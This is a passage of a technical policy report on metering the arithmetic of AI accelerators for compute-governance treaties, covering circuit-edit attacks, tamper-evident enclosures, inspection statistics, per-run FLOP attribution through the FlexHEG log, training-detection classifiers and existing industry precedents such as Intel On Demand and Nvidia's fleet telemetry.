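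Gallium tools can also still be used at 7 nm. In *FIB Circuit Analysis and Edit* (2020), Wong, Sidorov and colleagues used one to expose active circuitry on a 7 nm chip with "virtually no impact" on its function. The team included engineers from Amazon's chip-design company, Annapurna Labs. Staff at EAG Laboratories, a commercial laboratory, have completed edits at 7 nm, according to its customer note *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020). The lab's smallest direct hole was about 100 nm across, so reaching a target on an advanced chip takes extra steps.

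Both Intel and EAG had reasons to present their work favourably, but their edits show that at least some 7 nm circuits can be changed. The evidence for 5 nm is weaker because none of these sources describes an edit on a TSMC 5 nm chip, but designers should still assume that a state could make one.

An attacker can avoid the many layers of wiring on the front of the die by going in through the back, which EAG says is often the best route. On later processes that deliver power from the back, thinning the silicon would destroy the power connections, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*. Chips at 5–7 nm don't present this obstacle because their power comes in from the front.

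Small features make optical probing harder. In this attack, someone watches circuits at work through the back of the die. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) puts the resolution of the best tools at about 200 nm, a limit set by the wavelength of the light. At the H100's average density, a circle of that radius covers about a dozen transistors, so their signals blur together. The paper concludes that reading individual bits of a cryptographic key this way would be difficult on advanced processes.

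### How many chips an attacker would have to edit

Ansari argues that circuit editing does not scale, because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. How many chips it would take depends on how much computing the owner wants to hide. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year, so hiding 10²⁵ FLOP over a year takes

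10²⁵ ÷ (1.25 × 10²²) ≈ 800 chips

if the altered meters report nothing at all. EAG says an edit takes hours, costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and can be repeated on hundreds of samples. At eight hours and $5,000 each, 800 edits would take one machine running day and night about nine months and cost $4 million. A government could afford that. Hiding 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 8,000 chips and ten machines.

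These figures probably understate the attacker's difficulty. EAG's customers supply the design files that show where to cut, and their edited chips are test samples that don't have to run at 700 watts for a year. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) warns that even experts sometimes fail. Each failure could ruin an expensive accelerator. But the work may become easier to repeat. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) says some instruments can already store and replay a routine, and calls for much more automation.

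The designer has more control over the number of edits needed per chip. If all the counts pass through one unprotected wire, one edit may be enough to falsify them. The meter could send copies of each count over several separate routes and mark the chip as faulty when the copies disagree. It could also compare operation counts with active cycles, so that an attacker would have to falsify both consistently. Petrie's design, which uses thousands of blocks, goes furthest in increasing the number of edits an attacker would need.

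A backdoor planted at the factory avoids the problem of scale because one change to the design affects every chip. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. To find it, auditors would have to take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the approved layout. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of entire 10 nm chips for this kind of check. If the backdoor is in every chip, auditors need only a few samples, but they still have to recognise it among billions of transistors.

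### Enclosures for chips that draw hundreds of watts

A sealed enclosure is meant to stop an attacker before they reach the die. The best ones for small cryptographic processors surround the electronics with a fine mesh of conductors, and the device erases its keys if the mesh is broken. O'Gara and colleagues also describe enclosures that monitor radio reflections inside, and others that derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening this last kind changes the variations and destroys the key, even without power. The other kinds need a battery to detect tampering during shipping and storage.

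An enclosure for an H100 also has to let out 700 watts of heat. Removing it with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 39 litres per second, which requires large vents that someone could reach through. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat at one litre per minute, through two narrow pipes. Liquid cooling therefore suits a sealed enclosure much better, and many Blackwell systems already use it. The designer still has to protect the points where the pipes and cables enter.

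Repairs are harder to accommodate. The 100,000-chip cluster discussed earlier would have about 17,500 hardware failures a year. The table counts one enclosure opening per failure, which overstates the work because a restart fixes some faults. It also includes an assumed rate of one false alarm per enclosure every ten years.

| Enclosure around | Number of enclosures | Openings of each per year | False alarms per day in the cluster |
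|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 0.2 | 27 |
| Server with 8 accelerators | 12,500 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | about 1,400 | 13 | 0.4 |

Larger enclosures raise fewer alarms, but each opening exposes more chips. A technician who opened a rack about once a month would have regular access to 72 accelerators. With smaller enclosures, the operator could swap out the whole sealed unit and send it to a repair centre that the verifier supervises.

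If every alarm permanently disabled the chips inside, the cluster would lose a tenth of its accelerators each year to false alarms, whatever the size of the enclosures. Keeping the loss to 0.1 per cent a year would require no more than one false alarm per enclosure in a thousand years. A meter could instead erase its signing key but keep its total, and an inspector could later certify it again. The accelerator could keep working in the meantime, with the verifier counting that period at the accelerator's peak rate.

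Nobody has published a test of such an enclosure on a data-centre accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems. O'Gara and colleagues say existing methods need extensive testing on chips that produce this much heat and have such complex packaging.

### When tamper evidence is enough

Given these difficulties, Ansari proposes a lower requirement, under which an attack must leave evidence that an inspector can find, but the chip doesn't have to withstand a state's laboratory. The approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks declared nuclear material through records, surveillance and visits. A tamper-evident seal over the accelerator's package would need no battery and could not shut anything down by mistake.

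Random inspection works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors visit a fleet of 100,000 H100s each month and examine 100 chips chosen at random. An owner who wants to hide 10²⁵ FLOP over a year has to alter 800 chips. Inspectors would have a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one of them on a single visit, and would almost certainly find one over twelve visits. To hide the same amount of computation in three months, the owner would have to alter 3,200 chips, and inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one on a single visit.

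Those figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they notice only one in ten, their chance of detection in the three-month case drops to 27 per cent per visit. The seals therefore have to be very hard to copy or replace, and inspectors need a factory record of each seal and a way to tell tampering from ordinary wear. A seal over the package would not reveal a backdoor added at the factory, so some chips would still have to go to a laboratory.

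Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves and reach them before the owner can swap them. An owner who can delay a visit by a few weeks can remove altered chips and record them as broken. The registry helps because inspectors can demand to see every chip on it, including those reported as failed. A secret data centre filled with unregistered chips would escape this system.

Finally, tamper evidence deters only an owner who fears being caught, so it suits the minimally and covertly adversarial settings that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A state that has decided to leave a treaty can break the seals openly, and the other parties will learn from the meter only that something has changed. This warning is useful if they can respond before the state finishes training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a monthly visit would usually come after a run of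 that size had finished. A missing daily reading would alert them sooner.

### What a reading reveals about the developer

The owner also needs protection from the verifier. A meter reading contains no model weights or training data, but it can still reveal trade secrets. Suppose a rival obtained the total for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which turns C = 6ND into C = 120N². The rival would calculate

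N = √(3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 560 billion parameters

which is about 40 per cent too high, but close enough to be useful. Totals by number format would also show when a developer switched to 8-bit or 4-bit training. Daily readings would show when a large run began, whether it stopped early and how efficiently the software used the chips. For a company that mostly runs finished models, they would track customer demand.

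Counts taken every second could show the timing of individual training steps, and a record of every matrix shape would reveal much of the model's design. The meter needs the shapes to calculate each instruction's weight, but it can discard them immediately. Daily totals by format are enough for the treaty specification, so the chip should have no command that exports anything more detailed.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaks could also speed up an AI race, because developers would learn of rivals' progress or hurry for fear that rivals had learned of theirs. The concern is greater for military computing. They also recall the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, which was never widely accepted. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could become a tool for surveillance of legitimate users.

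The chip, or a secure processor for the whole cluster, could disclose less by reporting only whether a total is below an agreed limit. This works for a simple cap, but the verifier could no longer compare each chip's count with its electricity use, and would depend more heavily on the hardware it was trying to check. A compromise is to give detailed readings to a few inspectors inside the data centre and let only the fleet's total leave the site.

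Owners may also suspect that the meter secretly sends out their data. The random-looking numbers that Petrie's security blocks send out could conceal stolen data, but a meter can avoid most of this problem. It can report its totals in plain text, so that the owner can read each report before releasing it, and include no random number except one supplied by the verifier. The signature also looks random, but some schemes, including a widely used form of RSA, allow only one valid signature for each message, so a signature that the owner has checked with the public key cannot hide data.

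## Adding up chips into a training run

A meter reading covers only one chip, even if it is correct and signed, but the laws that created the demand for meters set their thresholds per model. A large training run uses thousands of chips, each of which may do other jobs before and afterwards. Most proposals don't address how to combine the chips' readings into a total for the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, want to halt training runs above a certain size, but the FLOP caps in their plan apply to individual chips.

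The obvious approach is to add up the meters of every chip the developer says it used, but the total is reliable only if the developer truthfully reports how it used its chips. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that a data centre spends 80 per cent of its compute on inference and 20 per cent on training, when all of it goes into one large run. If the meters totalled 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would declare 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took five times as much, even though every meter was correct. The developer could also declare consecutive runs as unrelated models when each one continued the last.

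### The FlexHEG log

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to follow the data. In their design, each accelerator's guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. They assume that it can already count its own accelerator's FLOP, which is the job of the meter. The log then works as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
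2. The guarantee processor creates an identifier for the new session and starts that session's FLOP count at zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The session count can be the increase in the meter's permanent total since startup. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. The log's entries add up to all the FLOP that could have contributed to the model since the "randomly initialized starting point" of training (Petrie et al.).

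### A run on three chips

Suppose chips A, B and C train a small model together. A does four units of work and sends the result to B and C. B does three more units of work on that result, and C does two. Both return their results to A, which does one more unit to combine them. The true total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units.

A naive method would have each chip pass on a single running total:

| Step | Single running total | FlexHEG log |
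|---|---|---|
| A does 4 units | A holds 4 | A: 4 |
| B does 3 units on A's result | B holds 4 + 3 = 7 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| C does 2 units on A's result | C holds 4 + 2 = 6 | A: 4, C: 2 |
| A receives both results and does 1 unit | A holds 4 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 18 | A: 5, B: 3, C: 2, which makes 10 |

The running total reaches 18 because it includes A's first four units three times. The log avoids this because A already has an entry for its own session, so the copies that come back from B and C change nothing.

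Adding up the three meters would also give 10, but only because the chips did nothing else. If C then used six units to answer customers' questions, the meters would total 16, while the model's certificate would still show 10. If C had done that work first, in the same session, the log would also show 16, because the guarantee processor cannot detect whether the earlier work affected what C sent. The log therefore gives an upper limit on the compute used to train the model. The developer could lower this limit by restarting C before the run, which would clear C's memory along with its session count.

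### The size of the log

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of a million sources would take up roughly 30 megabytes. This is about right, since each entry has a 16-byte identifier, a 12-byte count and one bit to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data, which adds up to about 28 megabytes for a million entries. Twelve bytes can hold a count of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any current chip could perform in its lifetime.

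Sending the log is harder than storing it, because training software often splits its data into many small pieces. A 30-megabyte log would add 3 per cent to a one-gigabyte transfer but make a one-megabyte transfer 31 times as large. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other, and suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of chips to shorten the log.

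A designer could also attach the log less often by extending a method proposed for streamed data. In that method, the guarantee processor sends the log at the start of the stream, with an allowance for any FLOP the chip might perform before the stream ends, and stops the stream if the chip exceeds the allowance. If one log covered a second of traffic, the allowance for 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak would be about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.001 per cent of the EU threshold. The allowance would not build up over time, because each receiver keeps the highest count it has seen for a session and never adds counts together within it.

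The log works only if a guarantee processor handles all the data entering and leaving each accelerator. A verifier who wants totals per model therefore cannot use the cheaper meter, which doesn't handle that data, and has to accept FlexHEG's slowdown, which has not been measured.

Each chip also has to rely on logs from the others. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with a key that all the recipients share. An attacker who broke into one recipient could use that key to forge messages from the sender, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their messages with their private keys. Because each chip keeps the higher count, a forged message could not lower a count that a chip already had, but it could raise one and make an honest run look too large.

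### Data from outside

A developer could try to get around the log by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor hashes everything that enters the cluster and logs the hash and the amount of data. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, but the log would keep a running total of them. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so it would be hard to bring in unnoticed.

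For larger amounts, Petrie and Aarne suggest two checks. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it to confirm that people wrote it, and vouch for its hash. Confirming this will be difficult for text from the web, much of which now comes from AI models. Alternatively, the rules could require the developer to prove that the hash had already existed for some months.

A delay would make the earlier work less useful without revealing it. Suppose that each workload may use up to 10²⁶ FLOP and that outside data must be three months old. A developer trying to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten consecutive workloads, which Petrie and Aarne say would take at least 30 months. Ten workloads have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months, not counting training time. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds' delay could be enough against workloads running in parallel,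 because chips in the same run exchange data constantly.

### How errors and missing chips combine

Whether the total comes from a log or from simple addition, it inherits the errors of the individual meters. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of chips, which is why a 5 per cent error on each of 10,000 equally busy chips becomes

5% ÷ √10,000 = 0.05%

of the total, while a shared bias does not shrink at all. Unmetered chips have the same effect as a shared bias, except that nobody knows how large it is. For a run that really used 10²⁵ FLOP, the meters would give these totals:

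| Fault | Metered total |
|---|---|
| Independent errors of 5% | 10²⁵, give or take 0.05% |
| Every meter reads 5% low | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Unmetered chips do 20% of the work | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Both of the last two | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

The 288-GPU job that Pedersen and colleagues investigated had a shared error, which adding more GPUs could not average out. Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, used a formula that ignored a step compressing each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512, so it counted about four times too many operations in part of the model. Two such errors affected 82 jobs. Excluding those jobs raised the correlation between the software's figures and the hardware counters from 0.53 to 0.78.

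Missing chips are the greater danger, because an owner can choose how many to leave out. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site would draw about 10 megawatts, which a utility would notice but could not distinguish from other industrial loads of that size. The owner could also generate the power on site. The FlexHEG log would help if unregistered chips exchanged data with registered ones, because the unregistered chips' results would arrive as outside data that the developer had to explain. The log could not show how many FLOP the unregistered chips had performed, and it would miss a run entirely on such chips.

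### What a correct total leaves open

Even if every chip is metered, someone has to decide which computation counts toward which model. In **distillation**, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose training the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training the smaller one took 10²³. The meters on the chips that trained the smaller model would show 10²³. The FlexHEG log would show slightly more than 5 × 10²⁵, because the larger model's outputs would carry a record of the compute used to train it. Both figures would be correct, so the law would have to specify which one counts. If a company routinely used its older models to produce data for new ones, the log for each new model would eventually include most of the company's past training.

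**Failed experiments**, by contrast, would usually be undercounted. A researcher may run hundreds of small tests to find the best settings and then type a few numbers into the final run. The log would record those few bytes as outside data but none of the FLOP used to find them. This omission is consistent with the EU's rules, which let providers leave out failed experiments.

**Synthetic data** fits those rules less well. Under the European Commission's approach, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must normally count the compute for all 100. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their log can miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing training examples. If the same chip wrote all 100 samples before sending the best ten, its session count would include the other 90, but the log would miss those 90 if separate chips wrote them and sent nothing.

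**Reinforcement learning** blurs the line between training and inference. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, which takes 2N FLOP per token, while training takes 6N. If a model generates an answer once, an older copy checks it in a second forward pass, and the software trains on it once, the total per token is

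2N + 2N + 6N = 10N

Training software may report only the 6N for updating the model. *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training language models to plan tasks, gives FLOP figures for the updates alone, because the software did not report the generation or the check against the older copy. According to the paper, generation should take the same order of magnitude of compute as the updates. If the developer generates four answers for every one it trains on, generation rises to 8N and the total to 16N, so the reported 6N covers less than 40 per cent of the work. A meter would count all of it, but an inspector could easily mistake the generation for work done for customers.

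**Splitting a run** between data centres or owners can hide it from anyone who sees only one of them. If five cloud providers each supply 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, none reaches the EU threshold, but their combined 1.25 × 10²⁵ exceeds it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the method could make it practical to spread larger runs across several owners. The verifier would need every provider's total and a way to link them, such as a shared customer registry or FlexHEG certificates that accompany the model.

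A more detailed record would settle some of these questions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that guarantee processors could log every operation and the data it used. They estimate that the log would take about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, which comes to a gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes a day, for 100,000 accelerators. The processors would have to analyse the log on site, and developers would have to trust them with a nearly complete description of how they train their models.

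### Telling training from other work

Researchers have also tried to identify training from how a chip behaves. An often-quoted accuracy of 95 per cent comes from classifiers tested on ten types of AI model using data from an academic computing cluster. According to Ansari, the classifiers used indicators such as power draw, network traffic and processor activity. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work, and Ansari warns that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

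*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier against deliberate attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari took nine basic readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, although it labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. It averaged 92 per cent accuracy against disguises it had not seen before, including some designed with knowledge of its inner workings.

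The classifier's weakest result, 43 per cent, was on disguised LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers, who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, hid short bursts of LoRA training among long stretches of inference. Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, with rates of at least 99.6 per cent on machines with up to eight GPUs. This is encouraging for governance because large runs need many chips.

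Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use ultimately reveals training, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it in inference. This works only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, since the owner could otherwise claim that it served three times as many. Their results also assume that the owner cannot falsify the energy readings, though a meter's secure processor could sign them along with the FLOP totals.

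An external sensor avoids relying on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software updated the model's parameters. Hidden LoRA training was again the hardest case, with detection rates of 48 to 88 per cent, but a rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

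Both classifiers learn to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a GPU's supply current during its declared work and flagged anything different. The declared work was one small language model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle on an H200. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

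The monitor's weak point is the recording of declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of that work. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the monitor miss every sample of one hidden run, without raising extra alarms that might have alerted the verifier. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor flagged ordinary scientific computing and a training program that threw away every update and so never changed the model.

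The chips in a typical large training run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, needed only two power readings a second to detect this pattern in at least 96 per cent of simulated training runs where the operator did not try to hide it, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

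The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, models trained this way also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to learn equally well. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

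These methods could help a verifier decide whether a declared split between training and inference is plausible. None of them identifies which model a chip was training, so they cannot replace the log.

### What fleet totals can rule out

A fleet's total is still an upper limit on what its chips contributed to any model, so a verifier can use it without attributing any of the work. Suppose a company has 2,000 H100s and their meters rise by 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. If the meters read at most 1 per cent low, the chips performed no more than

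8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.99 ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The company therefore cannot have used those chips to train a model from scratch past the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in that time, whatever it called the work. The verifier doesn't need to know about its experiments, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. But if unmetered chips might have done a fifth of the work, the limit becomes

8.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

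which is just enough for such a run.

For the largest developers, the limit is too loose to enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough for 125 runs at the threshold. The verifier could lower the limit by subtracting work it had verified as inference, but it would have to verify more than 99 per cent of the fleet's work to rule out a single run at the threshold. The limit is more useful for a higher threshold. If a treaty banned runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, verifying a quarter of the fleet's work as inference would bring the rest below the threshold.

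Checking by sample could make this affordable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the cost of recomputing declared answers. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, recomputing 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or less than three hours' work for one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. Matching results would be good evidence that the declared model produced those answers. They would not show whether the answers went to customers or into reinforcement learning, so the verifier would also need to check where they went before subtracting the work.

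Chips without compute meters give a much weaker limit on hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much work an owner could hide from a perfect power meter by running the declared work as efficiently as possible and using the saved energy for something else. On an A100, the cautious upper limit is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. The paper also describes a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the capacity.

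If those figures hold for a fleet, an operator with 10,000 A100s declared to be doing 16-bit work could hide up to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, just under the EU threshold. Under the paper's strictest conditions, which include rerunning the declared work, the most it could hide falls to 0.059 times capacity, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

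## Bringing a meter into production chips

A chipmaker that decided today to build a meter would not sell metered chips for several years, and data centres would keep using unmetered ones for years after that. A treaty signed in the meantime would have to rely on other checks.

### From specification to factory

Work starts with the specification, because nobody can rewire a finished chip. The chipmaker has to know early which number formats to separate and what the meter should do when it fails.

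Engineers then describe the counters and the secure processor in a hardware design language and simulate them to check for errors. This checking, called verification, often takes more work than the design itself. For a meter, engineers have to confirm that every matrix instruction adds the right weight to the total, even if the chip interrupts and restarts the instruction, and that no sequence of commands can lower the total.

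At tape-out, the chipmaker sends the finished layout to the foundry. A set of masks for a 5 nm chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and the wafers take three months or more to make. Chipmakers scatter some spare logic gates across a chip to fix small mistakes by changing only the wiring. The counters alone need about 2.6 million transistors, far more than those spares are meant to supply, so a chipmaker can't add a meter at this stage. Late changes can also delay production. Nvidia had to change a Blackwell mask in 2024 to get more working chips from each wafer, and volume production slipped towards the end of the year.

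Testing the counters on each finished chip would be quick. An H100 could multiply a hundred pairs of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in about 0.16 seconds at 70 per cent of its 16-bit peak, or somewhat longer if the test included 64-bit arithmetic. The test equipment uses special connections that can read and write the chip's internal registers, so an owner who found them open could rewrite the count. The factory would have to close off the meter's connections permanently before shipping, which would make it harder to diagnose chips that customers return.

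The factory would also have each chip generate its own private key, and would record the matching public key in the registry. A verifier could station an observer at the factory to check that the number of new keys matches the number of chips that passed the test.

### How long development and replacement would take

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take about four more years. Ansari applies these figures both to metering and to much harder mechanisms, such as cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. On these estimates, if work began in January 2027, the first metered chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

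Nvidia's release cycle makes the 18-month figure look optimistic for new silicon. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Designing a generation takes longer than the two years between releases, so the company works on several at once, and the main features of its 2028 chips are probably already fixed. Manufacturing, testing and scaling up production might take a year of an 18-month programme. The remaining six months would allow time to write firmware or add a few registers to an unfinished design, but hardly enough to specify and verify a secure processor that outside auditors have to examine. A meter begun in 2027 would more plausibly appear around 2030, towards the slow end of the range.

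By then, Nvidia will be making its new accelerators at 3 nm or below, so if it ever sells a chip with a purpose-built meter, that chip will probably not be at 5–7 nm. Most new accelerators at those nodes are likely to be Chinese.

The four-year deployment estimate is reasonable if the aim is to cover most of the world's computing power. Suppose installed computing power doubles every year, every new chip has a meter, and nobody scraps an old one. Unmetered chips would provide half of the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. But the old chips would still be just as fast, so a treaty meant to rule out hidden training runs would have to require owners to scrap them or accept inspections.

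Ansari adds that governments can impose hardware rules fairly easily while a few companies control advanced chipmaking, but that this concentration may end around the time the mechanisms are ready.

### What firmware can add to chips already sold

Firmware and software can reach existing chips much sooner. The table separates what they could add to an A100, H100 or Blackwell from what would need new hardware.

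| Function | Firmware or software | New board or package | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Estimate from tensor activity and clock speed | Little improvement | Exact totals by format, with no reset |
| Storing | Existing flash and the verifier's copy | Flash with replay protection, or an MRAM die | Antifuse total that nobody can lower |
| Signing | Existing device key, if new firmware can add the total to signed reports | Separate secure processor | Secure processor with its own wires to the counters |
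| Locating | Timed replies to known servers | No change needed | No change needed |

Judging by tests Nvidia's engineers ran, the estimate in the counting row would be accurate enough for EU reporting, so a firmware meter would suit a company that wants to document its training runs honestly.

It would be less useful against an owner who doesn't want to be metered, because that owner could refuse the update. Rollback protection would help only after the owner had installed the new version. An expiring licence could force owners to update. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists this as a purpose of offline licensing. But an expiring licence works only if the chip already checks for one, and an H100 in an isolated data centre will keep running without a licence.

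A manufacturer can still make metering software a condition of future sales or support. Nvidia recently did something similar with software that tracks its chips' locations.

### Intel On Demand

Several companies have sold chips with some of the parts a meter needs. According to CNAS, some firms already offer "operating licenses" that can remotely deactivate certain features.

Intel's version, On Demand, went further by including usage metering. Intel launched it in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. A customer could buy a processor with some specialised circuits switched off, then pay to unlock them with a signed licence that worked only on that processor. Intel also advertised a pay-per-use plan. Its Linux driver could read the processor's "meter certificate", which reported how much the customer had used the licensed features.

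Intel made the processors on a process comparable in density to TSMC's 7 nm, so On Demand is a precedent for combining licences with usage reports on a chip of this class. But it did not count a processor's total arithmetic, and Intel designed it to bill customers, not to check on a hostile government. Intel appears to have wound the programme down in 2025, when it archived the public software repository. Customers had little reason to welcome paying extra for circuits already inside a processor they had bought, so the programme's end is stronger evidence against the business model than against the engineering.

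### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining had more determined opponents. In 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a driver that looked for signs of the algorithm used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half when it found them. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

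In March, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the mining limiter. By August, the developers of one mining program had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards, and in May 2022, after about 15 months, miners got all of it back. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver released the next month.

An operation counter would avoid part of this problem because it doesn't have to recognise what a program is for. The limiter failed once programmers found ways to mine without triggering it, but a disguised matrix multiplication would still add to a meter's total. But a signed test driver could defeat a firmware meter just as easily. The manufacturer would have to keep test drivers away from metered chips, and the verifier would have to accept reports only from firmware that auditors had approved.

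### Nvidia's fleet telemetry

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, is the closest existing system to large-scale meter reporting. TRT World describes it as an optional program that customers install to monitor the health, performance and inventory of their GPUs. The program uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimates the chips' location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell first and was exploring ways to cover the A100 and H100 generations.

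On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The providers will use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

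Nvidia could use the same channel to collect daily FLOP estimates, which would solve much of the reporting problem for cooperative customers. But the owner would still control the computer running the software. Fleet Intelligence does not give the chip a FLOP total that survives a reset, so the owner could turn the software off, train a model without the training being counted, and turn the software back on.

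### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to passage, would also address the location of chips rather than the arithmetic they perform. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China and other restricted destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text, which would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or periodic on-site audits, so a manufacturer might comply through audits alone, without changing the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so owners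 could prepare for them.

The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill had:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years |
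| Use of enhanced mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

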